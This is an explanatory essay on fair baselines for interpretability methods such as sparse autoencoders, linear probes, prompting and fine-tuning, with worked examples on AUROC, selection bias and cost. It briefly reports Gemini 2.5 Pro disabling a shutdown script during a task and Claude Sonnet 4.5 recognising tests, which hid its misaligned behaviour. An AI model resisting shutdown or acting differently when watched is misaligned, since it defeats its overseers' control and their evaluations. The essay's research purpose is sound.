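# Choosing fair baselines for interpretability methods on downstream tasks

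## What is being compared, and why the comparison matters

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, usually by examining the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers value its methods both for science and for practical tasks, such as flagging dangerous requests or changing how a model behaves. Other methods can often do the same tasks, and some of them are old and take little compute. A baseline is the alternative method whose score a new method has to beat or add to, and the choice of baseline often decides whether an experiment counts as a success. Much of the recent argument is about the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit is called a latent, and people can often name what activates it.

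Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests to its chatbot. An engineer picks about twenty SAE latents, trains a small classifier on them with labelled examples, and finds that it separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. A colleague then trains an ordinary linear classifier on the model's raw activations with the same labels, and it does better, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training data. Without this comparison, the engineer might have concluded that the SAE had found the model's concept of harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported roughly this result in March 2025. Their linear classifier stayed near-perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), while the performance of the SAE-based classifiers dropped.

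The engineer's result shows that twenty latents carry enough information to sort the examples, but not that the SAE was necessary, since it computes its latents from the same raw numbers that the colleague used directly. The colleague's result settles the practical question, at least for this task, but doesn't explain what went wrong. Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, so even a flawless SAE would do badly here. The concept may be present, but the SAE may have missed it or learned a distorted version. Or the dictionary may contain accidental regularities of the training data alongside the real signal, with nothing to make a sparse classifier favour the signal. They took the result as evidence against SAEs as the right tool for work they cared about. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle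 whether the latents describe the model correctly.

### The methods

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector, called an activation, for every token at each of its layers. As a toy example, the activation for the last token of a request for help with a burglary might be $h = (0.2,\ 1.5,\ -0.4)$. In a real model, each activation holds hundreds or thousands of numbers.

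A linear probe is a linear classifier that someone trains on activations with labelled examples. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(h) = s(w \cdot h + b), \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $h$ is an activation of $d$ numbers, $w$ is a vector of $d$ learned weights, and $b$ is a single learned offset. The sigmoid function $s$ maps any total $t$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $p(h)$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. With $w = (0.5,\ 2.0,\ -1.0)$ and $b = -2$, the toy total is $0.1 + 3.0 + 0.4 - 2 = 1.5$, which gives a probability of 0.82. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy penalty, which is $-\ln p$ for a harmful example and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. In the toy example, the penalty is 0.20 if the request is harmful and 1.70 if it is not. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and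 colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, uses the same kind of probe without the offset.

The case for more elaborate methods began with individual neurons. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and that one has to separate these concepts before studying anything. SAEs are designed to separate them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes the premise and argues that most neurons in current models are understandable as they are. If this holds up, raw neurons are another baseline that SAEs need to outperform.

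An SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ ($m$ rows, $d$ columns) and its offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ ($m$ numbers) turn the activation into $m$ totals, one for each latent. The function $f$ then sets most of these to zero. One common rule, which *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies, keeps only the $k$ largest values. The result, $z$, is the vector of latents. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ ($d$ rows, $m$ columns) and its offsets $b_{\text{dec}}$ ($d$ numbers) convert $z$ back into an approximate activation $\hat{h}$. The dictionary size $m$ is usually far larger than $d$. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B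 model.

Each latent owns one column of the decoder, which is a direction in the space of activations, and the SAE describes an activation as a weighted sum of a few such directions. Say that one latent has the direction $(0, 1, 0)$ and another $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, and that the encoder sets them to 1.5 and 0.4 and all others to zero. With $b_{\text{dec}}$ at zero, the toy activation comes back as $(0.24,\ 1.50,\ -0.32)$, which is close to the original but not equal to it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective. It is the average, over a great many activations, of

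$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, 0.008 in the toy case. The second is a penalty $\Omega(z)$ for using many or large latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The objective uses no labels. A person, or more often another language model, describes a latent only afterwards, by looking at the text that activates it.

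An SAE is trained without labels, but an SAE probe, which is a classifier on a small set of the SAE's latents, uses labels both to choose the latents and to weight them. Kantamneni and colleagues average each latent over the positive training examples and again over the negative ones. They keep the $k$ latents whose two averages differ most (16 or 128 in most of their tests) and fit a classifier of the same form as the linear probe to those latents.

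Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest method replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, one concept in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues is the Golden Gate Bridge. To get a direction for it, one can take the average activation on replies that mention the bridge and subtract the average on replies that do not, or use the decoder column of an SAE latent that responds to bridges. Adding either direction to the activations should make the model mention the bridge even in an answer about pasta. Prompting can produce the same result by including "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" in the instructions. Few-shot fine-tuning instead updates the model's weights on a small set of examples, perhaps a few dozen replies that mention the bridge. Developers already use prompting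 and fine-tuning widely for this kind of control, so they are the natural baselines for steering.

Prompting needs only black-box access, which means sending text and reading replies. Probes, SAEs and steering need white-box access, which also lets the researcher read or change activations and weights. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, makes the same distinction for monitoring at Anthropic, separating reading a model's outputs and written reasoning from inspecting its internal activations. Black-box methods are easy to underrate. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes an investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down in the middle of a task. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority.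 They changed the prompt to make shutdown the priority, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation. This result is the baseline that a more elaborate white-box analysis of the same behaviour would have had to improve on.

### Scoring a detector with AUROC

Most of the detection experiments report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here are five invented requests with invented scores from two detectors.

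| Request | Harmful? | SAE probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help me break into my neighbour's house | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Write a message to trick my aunt out of her savings | Yes | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| What is the best way to kill weeds? | No | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | No | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Translate "good morning" into Polish | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Pairing each of the two harmful requests with each of the three harmless ones makes six pairs. The SAE probe's only mistake is ranking the weeds request above the fraud request, so it gets five of the six pairs right, an AUROC of 0.83. The linear probe gets all six right, an AUROC of 1.0. A tie would count as half a pair.

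AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors without an agreed threshold. Anyone who deploys a detector still has to pick one, and even a detector with a good AUROC can force a choice between errors. The SAE probe in the table, for example, either raises a false alarm over the weeds or misses the fraud. AUROC is also coarse on small test sets. With six pairs, one reversal lowers it by 0.17, which is one reason to prefer collections like that of Kantamneni and colleagues, where every dataset has at least 100 test examples and the average has nearly 2,000. When a baseline already scores 0.999, like the linear probe in the harmful-intent work, even a much better method can score only slightly higher on that test.

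### Why researchers turned to downstream tasks

For some time, researchers compared SAEs mainly on internal scores, which measure accurate reconstruction and few active latents, the two things the training objective rewards. These scores are easy to compute. Ideally, researchers would compare an SAE's dictionary with a list of the concepts the language model really uses, but nobody has such a list. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, could run that comparison only on artificial activations, mixed from 16,384 directions that the experimenter had specified in advance. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether real language models have a set of "true concepts" at all.

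An internal score is hard to convert into anything a user would care about. Bushnaq (2024) tried to do so on the forum LessWrong, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Replacing the activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them makes the model worse at predicting the next token. Bushnaq estimated that the best SAEs of the time usually reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. However, an SAE could lose much of what the model needs for prediction and still isolate the one concept a monitor is meant to detect. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the harmful-intent study, replied that the field did not know how to evaluate SAE quality.

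Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and later regretted it. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was never likely, and nobody could say what a smaller but non-zero error meant or how small it needed to be. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, likewise warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Readable latents are not much more reliable as evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that both probing and SAEs can yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

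A downstream task is one that someone can state and score without mentioning interpretability. Flagging harmful requests qualifies, unlike finding more interpretable latents, because someone can score it against labels regardless of what anyone thinks the latents mean. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious aims later, such as catching a deceptive model, they ought to make something possible now that was not easy before.

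Testing methods on downstream tasks is still indirect, though probably in a better way. The systems that worry safety researchers most do not exist yet, so the available tasks are mostly proxies for uses that nobody can test directly. A proxy can mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, which could score well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Success on a task also doesn't show that a method describes the model faithfully. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate usefulness from faithfulness for this reason, since a latent can predict a property well even if the model doesn't rely on that latent. Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much a single result should change their views. A single success or failure may be due to the choice of task rather than the quality of the method.

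### Three questions, three baselines

A score on a downstream task means little without a baseline to compare it to, and the right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to know.

People who design SAEs use the previous variant as the baseline to test whether a new one is better, which is a within-family comparison. Chanin describes progress on SAEs as a series of these comparisons, in which someone changes the sparsity penalty or the activation function and later work builds on whichever version did better. A linear probe is optional for this purpose, but beating an older SAE doesn't give people who use other methods a reason to adopt the new one.

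An engineer who has to ship a detector wants the best tool for the task, whatever kind of method it is. Finding it requires strong external baselines, such as a linear probe on the raw activations, a prompt or a fine-tuned model. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* shows how easy it is to use baselines that are too weak. The researchers wanted SAEs to win and kept finding promising results, which vanished once they looked hard for a strong alternative. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to a similar pattern across papers. Some favourable results for SAE classifiers came from comparisons with probes that read only the last token, and in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, much of the apparent advantage disappeared when the competing probe could use every token.

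A team that already has working tools may care only whether a new method adds anything to them. The right baseline is then the whole existing toolkit, compared with the same toolkit plus the new method. Kantamneni and colleagues call their version of this test the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they choose the method that does best on validation data (labelled examples held back for choosing between methods), record its score on separate test data, and then repeat the process with SAE probes among the candidates. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on three tasks and an SAE probe scores 0.80, 0.78 and 0.88. The SAE probe has the lower average, 0.82 against 0.85, but a team that could tell in advance which probe to use on each task would average 0.88 with both. The choice has to be made without the test scores, because using them would exaggerate the benefit of any added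 method. In the actual study, adding SAE probes brought no consistent gain.

These questions can have different answers within a single experiment. When Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat data, the SAE probes improved and closed about half the gap to the linear probe. They clearly outperformed the earlier SAE probes but still did worse than the linear probe. Neither comparison shows whether the improved SAE would have added anything to the linear probe, because that requires scoring the two together. The team had been willing to count a score slightly below the baseline in the SAE's favour, provided the SAE did something "non-trivially different" from the baseline. That standard is reasonable if the SAE is meant to be used alongside existing methods, but too lenient if it is meant to replace them.

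Some interpretability work doesn't need these baselines in quite this form. Google DeepMind distinguishes projects that contribute a method, for which comparison with baselines is crucial, from projects that explain a phenomenon. The main test of an explanation is whether it correctly predicts something non-obvious, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

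## What must be equal for a comparison to be fair

Even a well-chosen baseline can lose because it was given less data or effort. Suppose an engineer trains an SAE probe on 1,000 labelled requests and tries thirty settings, while a colleague spends five minutes writing a single prompt. If the probe wins, the labels or the extra effort may fully explain the result. A fair comparison gives both methods the same labels, the same access to the model, and similar amounts of computing power and tuning, or at least reports where they differ.

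In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Sam Marks asks researchers to show that their methods win a "fair fight" against methods from outside interpretability. In one example, a new technique uses white-box access and some data about honesty to make a model more honest. The baselines should include telling the model to be honest, putting the honesty data in a prompt, and fine-tuning the model on that data. If the technique still wins, access to the data can't explain the result, because the baselines had it too.

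### Which baselines to include

For most detection tasks, six baselines are enough to test the simple explanations for a good score. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Baseline | What beating it rules out | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, including a run on shuffled labels | The procedure finds patterns in noise | Never |
| Keywords, or a classifier on word counts (a bag of words) | Single words give the answer away | The input is not text, or the task is steering |
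| A prompt that states the task | A language model can already do the task on request | Running a model on every input costs too much |
| Linear probe | The raw activations already separate the classes | There are no labels, or no white-box access |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | The same examples work as well when they update the weights | Nobody can change the weights, or suitable examples are out of reach |
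| Black-box querying | The model under study reveals the answer under questioning | The answer concerns the input and not the model |

Prompting and black-box querying are easy to confuse. Prompting means asking a language model to do a task, such as deciding whether a request is harmful. Querying means investigating one particular model, for example by asking it many times and in many ways whether it has a hidden goal. *Pando*, a benchmark of models trained to follow known decision rules, shows why querying matters. It notes that many models with planted secrets reveal them when asked, so it also includes versions trained to give no reasons for their decisions, or false ones. Those versions better test whether a white-box method adds anything to querying.

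A chance baseline of 0.5 can be too low. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations still predicted whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy, on sentences it had not been trained on, because random transformations of text still carry information about the words. A method meant to show what a model has learned therefore has to beat the same method on a randomised model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists omitting such checks and failing to try scrambled labels among the field's common pitfalls.

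Marks's own work shows why a comparison should include the keyword baseline even when it looks too crude. The task was to classify people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, using labelled data that did not separate profession from gender. Marks and colleagues proposed a method called SHIFT, which finds units inside the model that seem related to gender and removes them. At the time they could think of only one reasonable competing method. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training a classifier does about as well. Word deletion would probably fail on a subtler task, but SHIFT might fail there too. Marks now worries that SHIFT is only "fancy token deletion", at least until someone finds a task where it works and deletion doesn't.

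A comparison can leave out a baseline that the task's conditions rule out, provided that the new method obeys the same conditions. For example, if there are no labels for training a linear probe, the new method can't use labels to choose SAE latents either. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning is the better tool for any problem that people can readily detect in a model's behaviour. Leaving out prompting and fine-tuning is especially hard to justify on such problems.

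### Starting with the simplest method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind, recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before trying anything elaborate. It also recommends prefilling, which means starting the model's answer with chosen words such as "My secret plan is" and letting it continue. It advises researchers to develop a new method only after these have failed on a task that matters, and then to test the new method against them. Which methods count as simple depends on what a team already has, so a team with trained cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, should treat them as a standard tool.

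The post's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it, despite years of work on them. A baseline can legitimately be left out for practical reasons. Fine-tuning, for example, was a less natural baseline here because it would have needed test scenarios realistic enough to fool the model, which could recognise text written by language models.

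One commenter on the post doubted that the ranking of methods would last. The commenter argued that prefilling works partly because current models are "kind of dumb" and don't check for it, and that smarter models will probably resist it. A white-box method that loses to prefilling today could therefore win later. The commenter proposed testing this on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known trait) with knowledge of prefilling. Another participant welcomed tests of one specific predicted weakness but doubted that broader findings from such models would generalize. The objection seems to be a good reason not to assume that today's ranking will hold, but it doesn't justify leaving prefilling out of comparisons now, since showing that a method has overtaken prefilling requires measuring both.

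Another reply, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, judges success at understanding a model separately from success at improving a chosen measure. It argues that a method can do well at the first without beating simple baselines at the second. Google DeepMind's post already allows for this because it distinguishes between explaining a phenomenon and contributing a method.

### Labels, and what it costs to pick a latent

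The interpretability method and the baseline should have the same labelled examples, but some uses of labels are easy to overlook. Trying twenty prompts on labelled data and keeping the best one uses labels, even though nothing is trained. So does choosing which layer to probe based on its accuracy.

The use of labels is least obvious when picking an SAE latent, because training the SAE itself needs none. But someone who wants the latent for harmful requests has to find it among thousands. If they score every latent on labelled examples and keep the best, they use those labels much as training a probe does. They could instead choose a latent by reading descriptions, which needs no labels but may take an analyst's time.

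A search this wide also produces good scores by luck. Take 72 harmful and 72 harmless requests, and a latent whose values have nothing to do with harm. Its AUROC will average 0.5, but on any particular set of examples it will land somewhat above or below. With $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative examples, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of these misses, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{145}{12 \times 72 \times 72}} \approx 0.048$$

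One useless latent will therefore usually score between 0.45 and 0.55. However, a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about the smallest size that Kantamneni and colleagues used, gives 16,384 chances to be lucky. The largest of that many independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.97 standard deviations above the mean. The best useless latent would then have an AUROC of about

$$0.5 + 3.97 \times 0.048 \approx 0.69$$

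on the data that selected it. With a million latents the figure rises to about 0.73, and with ten times as many labels it falls to about 0.56. The search can also miss something real. A latent whose true AUROC is 0.65 would lose to the best useless one about four times in five.

This calculation assumes that the latents have continuous values and are independent, and that the normal distribution is a good approximation far from the mean. The first two assumptions fail for real SAEs, and both failures make the estimate too high. Most latents are zero on most text, which creates many ties and lowers the standard deviation, to about 0.025 for a latent active on only 14 of the 144 examples. Latents also overlap in what activates them, so 16,384 of them may give only as many chances of a high score as a smaller independent set. With 1,000 independent latents, the best useless one would reach about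 0.66. A researcher can avoid these assumptions by repeatedly shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole search and recording the best score, which shows what scores chance alone produces with the same latents.

Held-out data solves the main problem, because a useless latent averages 0.5 on examples that played no part in the search, whatever it scored before. The split has to come before the selection. If someone picks the latent using all 144 examples and only then sets some aside to test a classifier, the test examples have already influenced the choice. Any further choice, such as how many latents to keep, needs its own validation data, separate from the final test data.

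Linear probes also need to be scored on held-out data, perhaps even more than single latents do. An activation usually has far more dimensions than there are labelled examples here, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. Its AUROC on the training data would be 1.0 even if the activations contained no information about harm. Comparing training scores would therefore favour the linear probe over a single latent, and comparing the latent's selection score with the probe's test score would favour the SAE.

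### Control tasks

Researchers who study probes met a version of this problem earlier. If a probe identifies nouns and verbs accurately, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much the probe could have learned by itself. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the random tags follow no rule of grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

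A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was very slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could also memorise most of the random ones, so its accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and left its accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%. Selectivity also reversed a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but were more selective on the second, by 31.4 points to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because word identity is easier to read from it.

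*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this reading of the control score, which assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. The paper tested a probe built from a prompt, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The doubt seems justified, because activations carry the identity of the word, which is all the control task requires.

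Control tasks are most useful when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, so that position still predicts the label but nothing else does. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

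An engineer who wants a working detector may not care whether a probe memorises words, as long as it works on held-out requests. Memorisation matters more if the detector has to handle new vocabulary, or if someone cites its score as evidence of what the model represents.

### Compute and tuning effort

Methods can differ by orders of magnitude in how much compute they need to run. In a 9-billion-parameter model such as Gemma-2-9B, each activation holds 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 7,000 arithmetic operations per token. An SAE encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 120 million, and prompting a second model of the same size needs roughly 18 billion. The difference hardly matters in a small audit but could decide which method a company can afford to run on all its traffic. The one-time compute for training the SAE should be counted separately, because many tasks can share the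 same SAE.

Tuning effort is harder to see in a finished paper. Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training, such as the layer or the penalty on large weights. Researchers usually try several combinations and report the best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good the best result would be, on average, after any given number of trials. Given validation scores from a random search, their estimate for $n$ trials is

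$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_v v\,\big[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big]$$

The sum runs over the distinct scores $v$, and $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less. Raising it to the power $n$ gives the chance that all $n$ trials scored $v$ or less, so the bracket is the chance that the best of them scored exactly $v$. Suppose three trials gave 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90. For $n = 1$ the formula gives the mean, 0.84. For $n = 2$ it gives $0.80 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 0.82 \times \tfrac{3}{9} + 0.90 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.862$. The estimate is slightly low because the formula can count the same trial twice.

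If scores vary between settings according to a normal distribution, the best of ten trials is on average 1.54 standard deviations above a single trial. If two identical methods have AUROCs that vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one gets ten trials while the other gets one, the first will look better by about 0.03 on average. Going from ten trials to a hundred adds only about one more standard deviation, so the worst mismatch is between a tuned method and an untuned one.

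If one method is tuned over more settings than another, a separate test set corrects only part of the resulting advantage. It removes the gain that came from luck on the validation set. But some settings really are better than others, and the gain from finding them by trying more settings remains on the test set.

The number of tuning trials can reverse a result. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression on word counts and of a convolutional neural network, classifying film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the network did with more. In another experiment, on two-way sentiment, they measured the budget in training time. Simple word vectors were best under two hours, a classifier on fixed ELMo activations was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning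 ELMo was best at around ten days. This experiment resembles the choice between a probe and fine-tuning, and an author who reported only one budget could have supported any of the three methods. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a later analysis, lists the influence of the tuning budget among Dodge and colleagues' key findings.

### When one method helps the other

A comparison also assumes that the two methods are used separately, but in real projects they often aren't. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.88 and an SAE probe 0.86. While reading the SAE's latents, a researcher notices that some harmful requests are mislabeled, corrects the labels, and retrains the linear probe, which now scores 0.93. Reporting 0.93 against 0.86 would credit the linear probe with a gain that the SAE helped produce.

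The remedy is to train both probes on both the original and the cleaned data, which separates the effect of the cleaning from the effect of the classifier. This still wouldn't show whether the cleaning needed an SAE. Someone who spent the same time reading the examples that the linear probe gets most confidently wrong might find the same bad labels. When people do the searching, a fair comparison must also match how much time they have and whether they know the answer in advance.

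Labels can also give a baseline an unfair advantage. If a language model wrote the labels, prompting the same model to do the task will look unusually good, because the test compares the model's answers with its own earlier judgements. Researchers who correct the test labels should do so without looking at which method each correction favours.

This sharing is a problem when someone uses the scores to decide which method deserves further research. It doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the best detector, for whom the linear probe with the cleaned data is the best option.

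### Equal budgets, or each method at its best

Matching every resource exactly still requires someone to choose the budget and the unit for measuring it, and either choice can decide which method wins, as the sentiment experiments show. Giving each method ten trials equalizes the number of trials but not the time, since ten trials of a linear probe may take a minute and ten rounds of fine-tuning may take a day. Methods with many settings also need more trials to tune well.

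The alternative is to get the best performance out of each method and compare the results. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but nobody can be sure when a method has reached its best performance, and people tend to try harder with their own methods. Dodge and colleagues found one published comparison in which the baselines probably had too small a budget. Marks says that a method should beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its inventors know of. This standard is demanding, as the SHIFT episode shows, because the rival turned up only later.

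Marks also distinguishes a fair fight from a "no holds barred" contest, in which competing methods may change the terms of the task. In the biography task, for example, someone could write new biographies in which gender and profession vary independently, and train a classifier on those. Marks concedes that SHIFT would almost certainly lose to this approach, but thinks a fair fight provides most of the evidence that an insight is real. That seems right for research, but someone who has to build the classifier should prefer the "no holds barred" contest unless collecting new data is impossible.

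For most papers, a mixture of the two rules works better than either alone. The situation in which people would use the method usually determines what labels and access they have, so the method and the baseline should face the same limits on both. Researchers have more choice over compute and tuning, so readers learn more from a curve of score against budget than from any single matched point. The "quiver of arrows" test, which adds a new method to an existing toolkit, needs the same limits on labels and tuning.

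Which method should be tuned most carefully depends on the claim. If the claim is that a new method is better, extra tuning for the baseline does no harm, because it makes a win more convincing. A method needs the most careful tuning when the claim is that it doesn't work. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make this complaint about the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which SAEs steered poorly. They found that SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, when a supervised procedure chose and labelled the latents. This is good evidence that the earlier test underestimated SAEs. But their procedure uses labels, so LoRA, which also learns from examples, is the right baseline for it, and the result doesn't show that SAEs can steer as well without labels.

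## Counting the cost of training a sparse autoencoder

Many tasks can share one SAE, while every new concept needs its own linear probe, so whether the high cost of training the SAE pays off depends on the number of tasks. Call the one-time cost of the SAE $F$, the cost of each task with the SAE $v$, and the cost of each task with the baseline $b$. For $N$ tasks, the SAE costs $F + Nv$ in total and the baseline costs $Nb$. These totals are equal when

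$$N = \frac{F}{b - v}$$

Suppose training an SAE costs 1 million dollars. Building a detector costs 5 dollars with the SAE, mostly for finding and checking a latent, and 50 dollars with a probe, mostly for labelling examples. The SAE saves 45 dollars per task, so it breaks even after about 22,200 tasks. If the cost per task with the SAE rises to 40 dollars, it breaks even after 100,000 tasks, and at 50 dollars it never does. Someone who downloads a public SAE pays nothing to train it, so their $F$ is zero and they save 45 dollars on the first task.

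The formula assumes that both detectors work equally well. If the SAE's detector raises ten more false alarms and each costs 5 dollars of a person's time to check, the SAE no longer saves money.

### What the public collections cost

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) gives unusually detailed figures for training a collection of public SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Each was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (over 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

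Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and 20% of that is about $6 \times 10^{22}$. On GPUs that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and rent for 2 dollars an hour, this compute would cost roughly 90,000 dollars. The salaries of the people who built the collection probably cost more.

Storage is harder to price. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that, on Google's infrastructure, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. But an outside team paying two cents per gigabyte per month would pay about $450,000 to store 20 pebibytes for a month, so it would probably do better to generate activations as needed.

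The compute needed for a single SAE also depends on what else its developers train. Training an SAE with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. But developers must first run the language model on all that text to collect its activations, which for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model can take about three times as much compute as training the SAE. Training even one SAE requires this whole run, but a team training SAEs for every layer can collect all their activations in the same run, so the compute per SAE is lower.

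Later collections are larger. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They describe the engineering as harder than for the first release but give no total for compute or storage. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 544 SAEs covering every layer of seven models, usually at two levels of sparsity. The team reused them for steering, finding redundant benchmark questions, classifying toxic text and further training the models.

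An SAE can also be very cheap to train. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a 7.91-hour training run on a single A800 GPU, using about 100 million tokens from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At 2 dollars an hour, that is about 16 dollars, which the first task in the example above would more than repay. But the run used a much smaller language model than Lieberum and colleagues did, and only a fortieth of the tokens they used for their smallest SAEs. Training a separate SAE for every layer would multiply the cost by the number of layers.

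### The price of a labelled concept

The supervised alternative looks much cheaper. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote training examples for less than $0.00006 each. At 144 examples per concept, the data costs less than one cent for one concept and less than about $140 for 16,000 concepts. The true cost is probably lower, because half of the examples are negatives that all the concepts share.

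This price leaves out collecting activations and training the probes, which add little. At 200 tokens per example, running all 144 examples through a 9-billion-parameter model takes a second or two on the GPU assumed above, and fitting a linear probe is also quick. Checking the labels by hand could add far more. At ten seconds per example, each concept takes 24 minutes, which costs 12 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. Checking 16,000 concepts would cost 192,000 dollars, over a thousand times the cost of generating the data. Nobody would check that many by hand, but anyone who relies on a detector for something important should check its examples.

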